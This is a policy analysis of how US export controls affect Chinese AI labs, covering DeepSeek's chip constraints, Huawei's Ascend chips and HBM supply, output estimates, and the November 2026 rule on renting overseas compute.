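DeepSeek estimated from reasoning benchmarks that V4-Pro trailed the best American models by roughly three to six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the gap at about eight months in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Some of the difference may come from CAISI's broader set of tests, since DeepSeek reported a wider gap in knowledge than in reasoning. Both evaluators have a stake in the result, because DeepSeek was assessing its own model and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek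 AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that previous DeepSeek models trailed American ones in performance, security and cost.

DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro on 13 August, about a month later than planned. It was then trying to regain ground against Chinese rivals and was adding staff, computing capacity and funding, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). At the same time it doubled developers' rates at peak hours, as DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) had described in July. The pricing suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips, since a company with spare chips has little reason to push customers towards quiet hours. By October DeepSeek had also released a smaller model, V4.1 Flash.

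In its technical writing, DeepSeek has been fairly direct about a shortage of chips. Zhao and colleagues explain that the network built for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over 2,000. This was only one cluster, not all the chips the company could use, but DeepSeek had planned for a cluster up to eight times as large and blamed the rules for not getting it.

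### From Nvidia to Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious substitute for Nvidia's, but DeepSeek has had much more success using them to run models than to train them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Ascends, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Almost a year later, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training while doing well in inference. In training, one faulty chip or link can stop the whole cluster.

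In June, a team led by Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, which prompted Feng's article. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, traces the announcement to the Shenzhen government and says that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters. This shows that a very large model can fit and learn on Ascends, but not that the chips could have trained it from scratch. Post-training took only 0.2% of the chip-hours for V3, though reinforcement learning has since increased that share at many labs.

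The evidence on inference is better. DeepSeek tested V4's method of hiding communication delays on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and found that it ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Ascends. It said that its live service had proved the chips' worth, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that requests to V4.1 Flash averaged 98,000 tokens of input, the median wait for the first word was 277 milliseconds, and each chip brought in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour. These figures cover two hours of one day, which DeepSeek chose, so they show that the service works but not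 how well it performs in a normal week.

DeepSeek now wants to train on Huawei's Ascend chips too. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, chief executive Liang Wenfeng told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority and that Huawei might begin delivering training chips in the fourth quarter. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends. The Ascend 950 would be the main training chip, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). DeepSeek is also helping to design later Huawei chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

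Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain why Huawei and DeepSeek need each other. Huawei has no frontier lab to prove that its chips can handle the best models, and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. That may be right for inference, where the switch is already under way, but for training it is still a forecast, because DeepSeek's V5 model is only planned.

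### Allegations about banned chips

US officials and unnamed sources have repeatedly accused DeepSeek of using chips it could not have obtained lawfully. A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used shell companies to get around the controls, and the company allegedly acquired an unknown number of H100s, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

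In December 2025, The Information reported that smugglers had brought some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into China for an upcoming DeepSeek model. According to Bloomberg's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), data centres in countries where the sale was legal first installed the chips and passed inspection by companies that develop server equipment. The servers were then allegedly taken apart and the chips shipped to China.

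Two months later a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* notes that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

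The two accounts agree, but they may share a source, and neither comes with evidence that outsiders can examine. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model. If it did, finding no traces wouldn't show whether it had used them. V4's size doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used Blackwells, because at V3's speed, 10,000 H800s could have done the V4-Pro pre-training run in about 33 days. A lab with enough lawfully bought chips therefore wouldn't have needed Blackwells, but the number of H800s DeepSeek has is not publicly known.

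### Did the controls fail, or work late?

V3 is a good test of the October 2022 rule, which did badly. DeepSeek's engineers had to find ingenious ways around the slower links, but they still got a normal share of the chip's peak speed. V3 is poor evidence about the rules that have applied since October 2023, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had been free to sell before then. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before there were any controls.

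A ban on new sales takes time to limit a lab because its old chips keep working. The cluster that trained V3 could repeat a run of that size every 54 days. The ban starts to limit a lab when it wants a run several times larger than its existing chips can handle, and by 2026 there were signs of this at DeepSeek. Its largest published run grew threefold in the sixteen months between V3 and V4, while OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 alone.

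But these signs have other possible causes. DeepSeek was raising money in 2026, so it may have lacked funds as well as permission to buy chips. Peak-hour prices are also weak evidence of the effect of export controls, because Anthropic had to ration its subscribers' usage that same year despite having more than a million H100e. And if the allegations about Blackwells are true, V4 shows that enforcement failed and is weak evidence of what DeepSeek can do with lawful chips.

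On balance, "working late" describes the controls since 2023 better than "failing" does, mainly because DeepSeek itself blames the rules for the size of its cluster. This conclusion deserves only modest confidence, because nobody can observe the models DeepSeek would have built with 16,000 chips. The controls also gave one of China's best engineering teams a strong reason to make Huawei's chips usable, and that team now gives the resulting software away. Supporters of the controls tend to leave out this drawback. If DeepSeek does train V5 on Ascends, the number of good chips Huawei can make will matter more to it than what Nvidia is allowed to sell.

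## Huawei's Ascend chips: training without American hardware

A Chinese lab that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips no longer needs an American export licence or Beijing's permission to import. But the chips are slower, their software is less mature, and the lab has to wait for them because Huawei can't make nearly as many as Chinese companies want. So far, the labs have often used Chinese chips for inference but have rarely trained large models on them from scratch.

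### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, has two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR came out early in 2026 and is mainly for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's text. Prefill handles many tokens at once, so it needs fast arithmetic more than fast memory. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for training and for generating answers token by token.

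The 950's specifications come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote speech by one of Huawei's chairmen. The 960DT's speed comes from *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), and its memory from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026). The speed of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is a rough figure derived from Epoch AI's comparison with the 950. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point format, so its speed is converted from the 16-bit figure.

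| Chip | Speed (H100e) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.4 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 to 9 | 288 | 22 | no figure |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 700 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | no figure |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | no figure |
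| Ascend 960DT (early 2027) | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 | no figure |

The 950 does half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, a chip from 2022, and less than the 910C it replaces. But the 950DT's memory is faster than the H100's, so it suits inference better than training, as Nvidia's H20 did. If the 960DT arrives as planned, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth.

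McGuire and Epoch AI both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. They relied on Huawei's 2025 timetable, which scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT nine months earlier. Rubin would then be only about nine times as powerful as Huawei's best chip for most of 2027, provided Huawei can make the 960DT in quantity.

Ascend chips also lag further behind Nvidia's in practice than their peak figures suggest. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 76% on paper. Huawei's software, CANN, is more than ten years younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help adapt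 their training code.

Whether Ascend chips are expensive depends on what a lab could buy instead. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth. But a Chinese lab can't lawfully buy a B300, and by late October an H200 in China cost more than $110,000, including its share of the server. Even if Huawei's recent 60% price rise takes the 950DT to $32,000, the chip offers more arithmetic per dollar than an H200 at $110,000.

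### Linking many weak chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by joining more of them into one system, which it calls a SuperPoD. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs, while Huawei's first SuperPoD links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. This SuperPoD, sold as a cloud service called CloudMatrix 384, reaches 300 petaflops (300,000 trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

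Huawei's SuperPoDs are meant to keep chips from waiting for data. According to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips in ordinary servers. It also says that, in a simulation, SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips raised the share of their peak speed that chips achieved 2.75-fold. Another Huawei executive at the same event put the increase at 1.75-fold, from 20% to 35%.

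The two figures are hard to reconcile. If communication takes a share *c* of the time, removing all of it speeds up training by at most

1 ÷ (1 − c)

If communication takes 40% of the time, eliminating it would yield a 1.67-fold speedup. A 1.75-fold speedup would require communication to take 43% of the time, and a 2.75-fold speedup would require 64%. The lower claim is therefore more believable, though it would still require a nearly perfect network.

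Real networks perform worse as they grow. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 GPUs can send data to one another simultaneously at their full speed of 900 gigabytes per second each. CloudMatrix does the same for 384 chips at 400 gigabytes per second each. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't maintain full speed among all 8,192 chips of its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Huawei advertises about 1,000 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction, but this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and a crowded link may then slow data headed for a distant chip.

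How much this matters depends on the model. Mixture-of-experts models suit a SuperPoD fairly well, because each chip can hold just a few experts and the messages between chips are small. Engineers still have to place the experts so that most traffic stays local. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast data moves between distant parts of the system.

The most obvious drawback is higher electricity use. A 910C uses as much power as an H100 but does only three-quarters as much 16-bit arithmetic. The chips alone in a CloudMatrix draw about 269 kilowatts, while 120 B300s with the same total speed would draw 144. The links between chips add to this. Copper cables can connect only two neighbouring cabinets, so larger systems need optical links, which use power to turn electrical signals into light and back. For its newest system, the Atlas 960E, Huawei replaced 48,000 optical modules with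 5,500 larger units and says this saves 550 kilowatts, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). That is 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips, almost a fifth of what a 910C uses. China can probably cope with this drawback more easily than the others, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

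Larger systems are harder to keep reliable because they have more chips and links that can fail. Suppose each chip, with its links, fails once in five years on average. A rack of 72 then has a failure about every 25 days, and a system of 8,192 has four or five a day. A lab that needs five Ascend 950s to replace one B300 also gets five times as many failures if the two chips are equally reliable. Huawei tries to limit disruption by detecting faults in optical links and switching paths before the software is affected. It promises 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, or about 18 hours of downtime a year, but customers haven't yet been able to test that.

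Huawei's largest designs have also been slow to appear. The Atlas 950 it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, not 8,192, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*. In Xu's speech, Huawei had promised up to 15,488 chips for the 960 generation, nearly four times as many as in the Atlas 960E. Smaller systems may be the sensible choice, since a 4,096-chip system with 960s does as much arithmetic as an 8,192-chip system with 950s and has half as many chips that could fail.

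### Making the processors

The best chip factories draw circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that China can't buy. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines with a longer wavelength and exposes the finest layers several times to get the same detail. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

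SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold density lead until 2030, because its processes will improve too. SMIC's next step should raise density by only about 20%, so most of the fourfold speed-up that Huawei plans from the Ascend 950 to the 970 has to come from using larger pieces of silicon or more of them in each chip.

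Larger pieces, called dies, run into the problem of yield, the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that SMIC's yield was below 50% and TSMC's about 90% for comparable processes. If defects fall randomly on a wafer,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

so a larger die is much more likely to have a defect. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Take an illustrative yield of 40% for the larger die. The same wafer would then yield 58% with the smaller one and hold about 1.7 times as many of them, which makes 2.4 times as many good dies. Each of them is a third slower, but the wafer still provides about 60% more computing power.

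TSMC produced almost 3 million dies that ended up with Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and a teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies along with Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei's dependence on TSMC probably explains why it replaced the 910C with a slower chip, the 950. McGuire suggested in December 2025 that the drop in speed showed SMIC was struggling, and that TSMC might have made nearly all the earlier chips. The 950 is a better measure of what China can manufacture itself, although its production relies on imported machines.

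### The shortage of HBM

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output even more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted its export in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese makers, mainly CXMT, which was only starting to make HBM in quantity this year.

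Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, divided by the memory they use:

| Chips | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Huawei describes the memory in both versions of the 950 as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory more like that in phones and laptops, because its bandwidth is so low and a picture of the chip seems to show the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. If so, the 950PR lets Huawei sell processors for which it has no HBM, but it is a poor chip for training.

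Only the 320,000 950DTs combine Huawei's new processor with fast memory. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia to run its models, The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. One medium-sized lab would take at least half of a year's production, leaving little for Alibaba, ByteDance and everyone else. Huawei has acknowledged the shortage, in what *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) calls "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up".

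Better processors won't relieve the shortage of HBM by themselves. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice as much memory, so a given supply of HBM provides the same total computing power with either chip. Nvidia, by contrast, is getting more computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI divides the difference between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors:

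- 2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028, CXMT should have 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. That would close most of the gap in memory, but weaker processors would then hold Huawei back almost as much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to only 11% of Nvidia's.

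These figures cover only chips with Chinese HBM, so they exclude the 950PR. Including it brings the 2026 total for chips with Chinese memory of either kind to about 500,000 H100e, four times the total for the HBM chips alone. Huawei's position also looks better on memory bandwidth, which matters for inference, than on arithmetic throughput.

### How much Huawei produces

Analysts disagree about Huawei's output, partly because Huawei doesn't publish it. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put output at 200,000 Ascend chips, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. McGuire had used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate at the time.

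*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The table converts these figures to H100 equivalents (H100e) using total processing performance (TPP), which makes a B300 worth 3.4 H100s instead of 2.5 because TPP counts the chip's 4-bit speed. Epoch AI's output estimates also use TPP, as do McGuire's compute figures, which are calculated from his chip numbers.

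| Estimate for 2026 | Date | Ascends | Compute (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | October 2025 | no figure | 210,000–550,000 | 0.9–2.3% of US output |
| McGuire, central | December 2025 | 1 million | 630,000 | under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high | December 2025 | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | under 4% of Nvidia's |

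The Institute for Progress, McGuire and Feith all argue for strict export controls, and a low estimate helps their case that Huawei can't replace Nvidia. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Epoch AI's estimate is well above those that supporters of the controls published in 2025, except for McGuire's high case. It is also consistent with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year.

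Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of up to six, but all of them are a very small share of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty range, Epoch AI puts the share no higher than 6%. Huawei's Xu said in 2025 that mainland China would lag in chip processes "for a relatively long time", which is why the company concentrates on systems. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks better packaging, optical links and software are narrowing the "effective gap". He may be right about the performance of a single system, but better links don't increase Huawei's supply of HBM.

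### Models trained on Chinese chips

Few large models have been trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which the speech-technology company iFlytek released in January 2024. iFlytek's reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later.

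Huawei also trains models, including its Pangu series, on its own chips. As of July 2025, all its disclosed runs had used only several thousand Ascends, which is enough to train a respectable model. At 30% of their peak 16-bit throughput, 5,000 Ascend 910Bs (the generation before the 910C) would need about 68 days for a run the size of DeepSeek's V3. A run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would take them more than three years.

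The best-documented case from 2026 is a much smaller model, GLM-Image, an image generator that Z.ai trained entirely on domestic chips. Z.ai boasted of this in a job advertisement, which Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found while studying vacancies at six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest models.

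Job advertisements are useful evidence because a company has little reason to ask for skills it doesn't need. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its main inference system with CUDA and another Nvidia software library. In a second advertisement, it favoured applicants who had worked on inference, training or communication with Ascends or with chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. So ByteDance was running models on Nvidia chips and preparing to use others. Wu and colleagues conclude that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. They call this a best guess, since job advertisements don't show how many chips a company has or how it divides them.

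Speed only partly explains why the labs avoid training on Ascends. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs could do a run the size of GPT-5's in about three weeks if they reached 20% of their peak 8-bit speed, as DeepSeek's H800s did for V3. At a quarter of that efficiency, it would still take only three months. The obstacle is keeping so many chips working together. DeepSeek has already given up one attempt to train on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers on site. Training also takes chips away from serving paying users, which Ascends already do well.

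### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

China wanted its own AI chips long before October 2022. A 2017 government plan listed hardware among the country's weaknesses in AI, and large state funds followed. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019 and began work on the network for its SuperPoDs in 2019. But this doesn't show what would have happened without American pressure, because Huawei was an early target. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC.

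Cutting China off from foreign suppliers has clearly raised demand for Huawei's AI chips. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. As late as 2024, when Nvidia could still sell its weakened chips, China lawfully received about a million of them, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Huawei now sells everything it can make, at rising prices, though Beijing's own limits on imports are partly responsible. Feith argues that controls don't drive China's push for self-sufficiency, since China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars, where it faced no comparable controls. Those examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, but being cut off can still have an effect.

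Demand of this kind improves software, because customers find faults and fix them. According to 财经网, 61% of CANN's developers now come from outside Huawei, the first time outsiders have been the majority. Controls probably also hastened the development of Chinese memory. Huawei used Korean HBM while it could get it, and the 950 is its first AI chip with memory of its own design. CXMT would probably have moved into HBM eventually, but it would have had a harder time finding customers for its first, inferior versions if Samsung and SK Hynix had been free to sell to China.

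Controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many Ascends SMIC can make and how good they are, without reducing demand for them. The clearest example is EUV lithography machines, which the US and the Netherlands have kept from China since 2019. Other equipment is easier to get. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that China was still buying enormous amounts from Japanese and Dutch companies, and from American ones that ship from other countries. If he is right, some of the growth in Chinese chip and memory production depends on machines that the US and its allies could still withhold.

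The controls have probably sped up China's chip effort while holding back its results. On Epoch AI's estimates, the second effect is much larger through 2028. After that, the balance depends more on memory and equipment. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026, but at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

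## ByteDance and rented chips abroad: the remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't get enough Ascends or H200s at home could rent Nvidia's best chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. American rules mostly allowed this until November 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best-known case. BIS's remote-access rule of 19 November is meant to stop such rentals for anything larger than a small cluster.

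### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands. A company that rents a chip over a network receives none of these. It sends its data and programs to the data centre and downloads the results. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

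BIS wrote the first of these opinions before anyone was training large language models. For a lab training such a model, renting chips is almost as good as owning them, because a training run produces a file. A Chinese lab could train a model on rented chips that it was not allowed to buy, then copy the file home. At 8 bits each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

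American rules did restrict who could own the chips. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reaffirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to 황 (2026), in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's B300s, but it could still rent the same chips from an American or Malaysian owner.

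### ByteDance's overseas compute

According to 황, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Malaysia attracted many of these data centres with fairly cheap land and electricity.

ByteDance's largest known foreign cluster is a joint project with Oracle in Southeast Asia. The research firm SemiAnalysis has reportedly described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. The cluster was expected to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s in the summer of 2026, or about 625,000 H100e, roughly what SpaceXAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Its total TPP would nearly equal that of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

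The size of the Oracle cluster was a projection, and public evidence doesn't show how much of it Oracle has built. ByteDance's place among Oracle's customers may also have changed, because OpenAI has signed contracts with Oracle worth about $300 billion.

ByteDance is a private company and doesn't publish what it pays for foreign compute. A rough figure for the Oracle cluster comes from the $3.96 an hour that a GB300, a close relative of the B300, cost on a three-year contract in August 2025:

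250,000 × $3.96 × 8,760 hours = $8.7 billion a year

That is a little over half of OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025. A customer of ByteDance's size might have negotiated a lower price, but a contract signed during the 2026 shortage could have cost more.

The accounts of DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore, show that it got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. Its two largest customers together accounted for 84.3%. In October DayOne still secured about $3.67 billion of additional financing to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The revenue figures do not indicate how many chips the largest customer uses.

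Outsiders also can't tell how ByteDance divides its foreign chips among training, answering users and recommending videos. TikTok's users are outside mainland China, so ByteDance would need some data centres abroad even if it could buy any chip it wanted in China. ByteDance is therefore a harder case for regulators than a lab that rents abroad only because it can't import the hardware.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

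In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control foreign data centres. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in January 2025 and set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy fairly freely, most of the world could buy limited quantities, and China and other embargoed countries were shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced AI models.

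Malaysia was in the middle tier, so the rule would have limited the chips available there for ByteDance to rent. SemiAnalysis expected it to hurt data-centre operators with large plans in such countries, and named Johor as one of the places it might affect. But the firm doubted that total chip shipments would fall much, because developers could build in allied countries instead and large American cloud companies could take over some projects elsewhere.

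The rule measured quantities in aggregate TPP, the sum of every chip's TPP. Under one exemption, exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million or more, according to JD Supra. A shipment of only about 200 H100s would reach that threshold.

Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but shortly before then, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the guidance that BIS issued in the meantime as largely a restatement of existing policy. An exporter might need a licence if it knew that its chips would train a model that China could use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but a company training a commercial chatbot could continue to rent chips.

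### How the new rule came about

The replacement rule took eighteen months. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over cloud access to restricted technology, but the Senate did not take it up. By August BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

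By early November, before the government acted, Nvidia was telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). Days later, a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips, made a stricter policy more likely. Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity abroad before it came. One major Chinese cloud provider discussed securing Nvidia chips, and smaller labs considered approaching Southeast Asia's big rental companies, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

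BIS released the rule on 16 November. A draft had named seven countries for new licence requirements, but the published version left out Norway and South Africa. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

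This unusual origin could affect enforcement. BIS has to process the licences and investigate violations, and for months its head had reportedly been pressing staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. According to 황, Axios also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held up a crackdown on chip diversion that President Trump had ordered. The White House and the Treasury evidently wanted a tougher policy than Commerce had been pursuing.

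### What needs a licence

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to certain customers. In the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding questions. Because renting itself does not require a licence, BIS could restrict remote access while leaving much of its 2009 opinion in effect.

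The customers in question are companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other countries under an American arms embargo, and any company whose ultimate parent is there. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because its parent has its headquarters in Beijing. Compute is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

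The B300, one of the chips that Chinese companies have been renting, performs about 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

Operators usually install B300s in servers of eight, so 28 servers exceed the threshold. Nvidia's GB200 reaches it at 300 chips, or just over four racks, and the newer Rubin would reach it at fewer than 100. TPP counts the B300's 4-bit speed, but in 8-bit arithmetic 222 B300s match only about 555 H100s. A customer that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore gets less useful compute within the limit from B300s than from H100s.

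Even DeepSeek's modest V3 cluster was well over the threshold. The table compares it with larger clusters, using a TPP of 40,000 for each chip at Colossus 2.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 training | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth training | 32,000 H100s | 507 million | 42 |
| ByteDance and Oracle, projected for summer 2026 | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 13.5 billion | 1,125 |
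| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 in June 2026 | 440,000 Blackwells | 17.6 billion | 1,470 |

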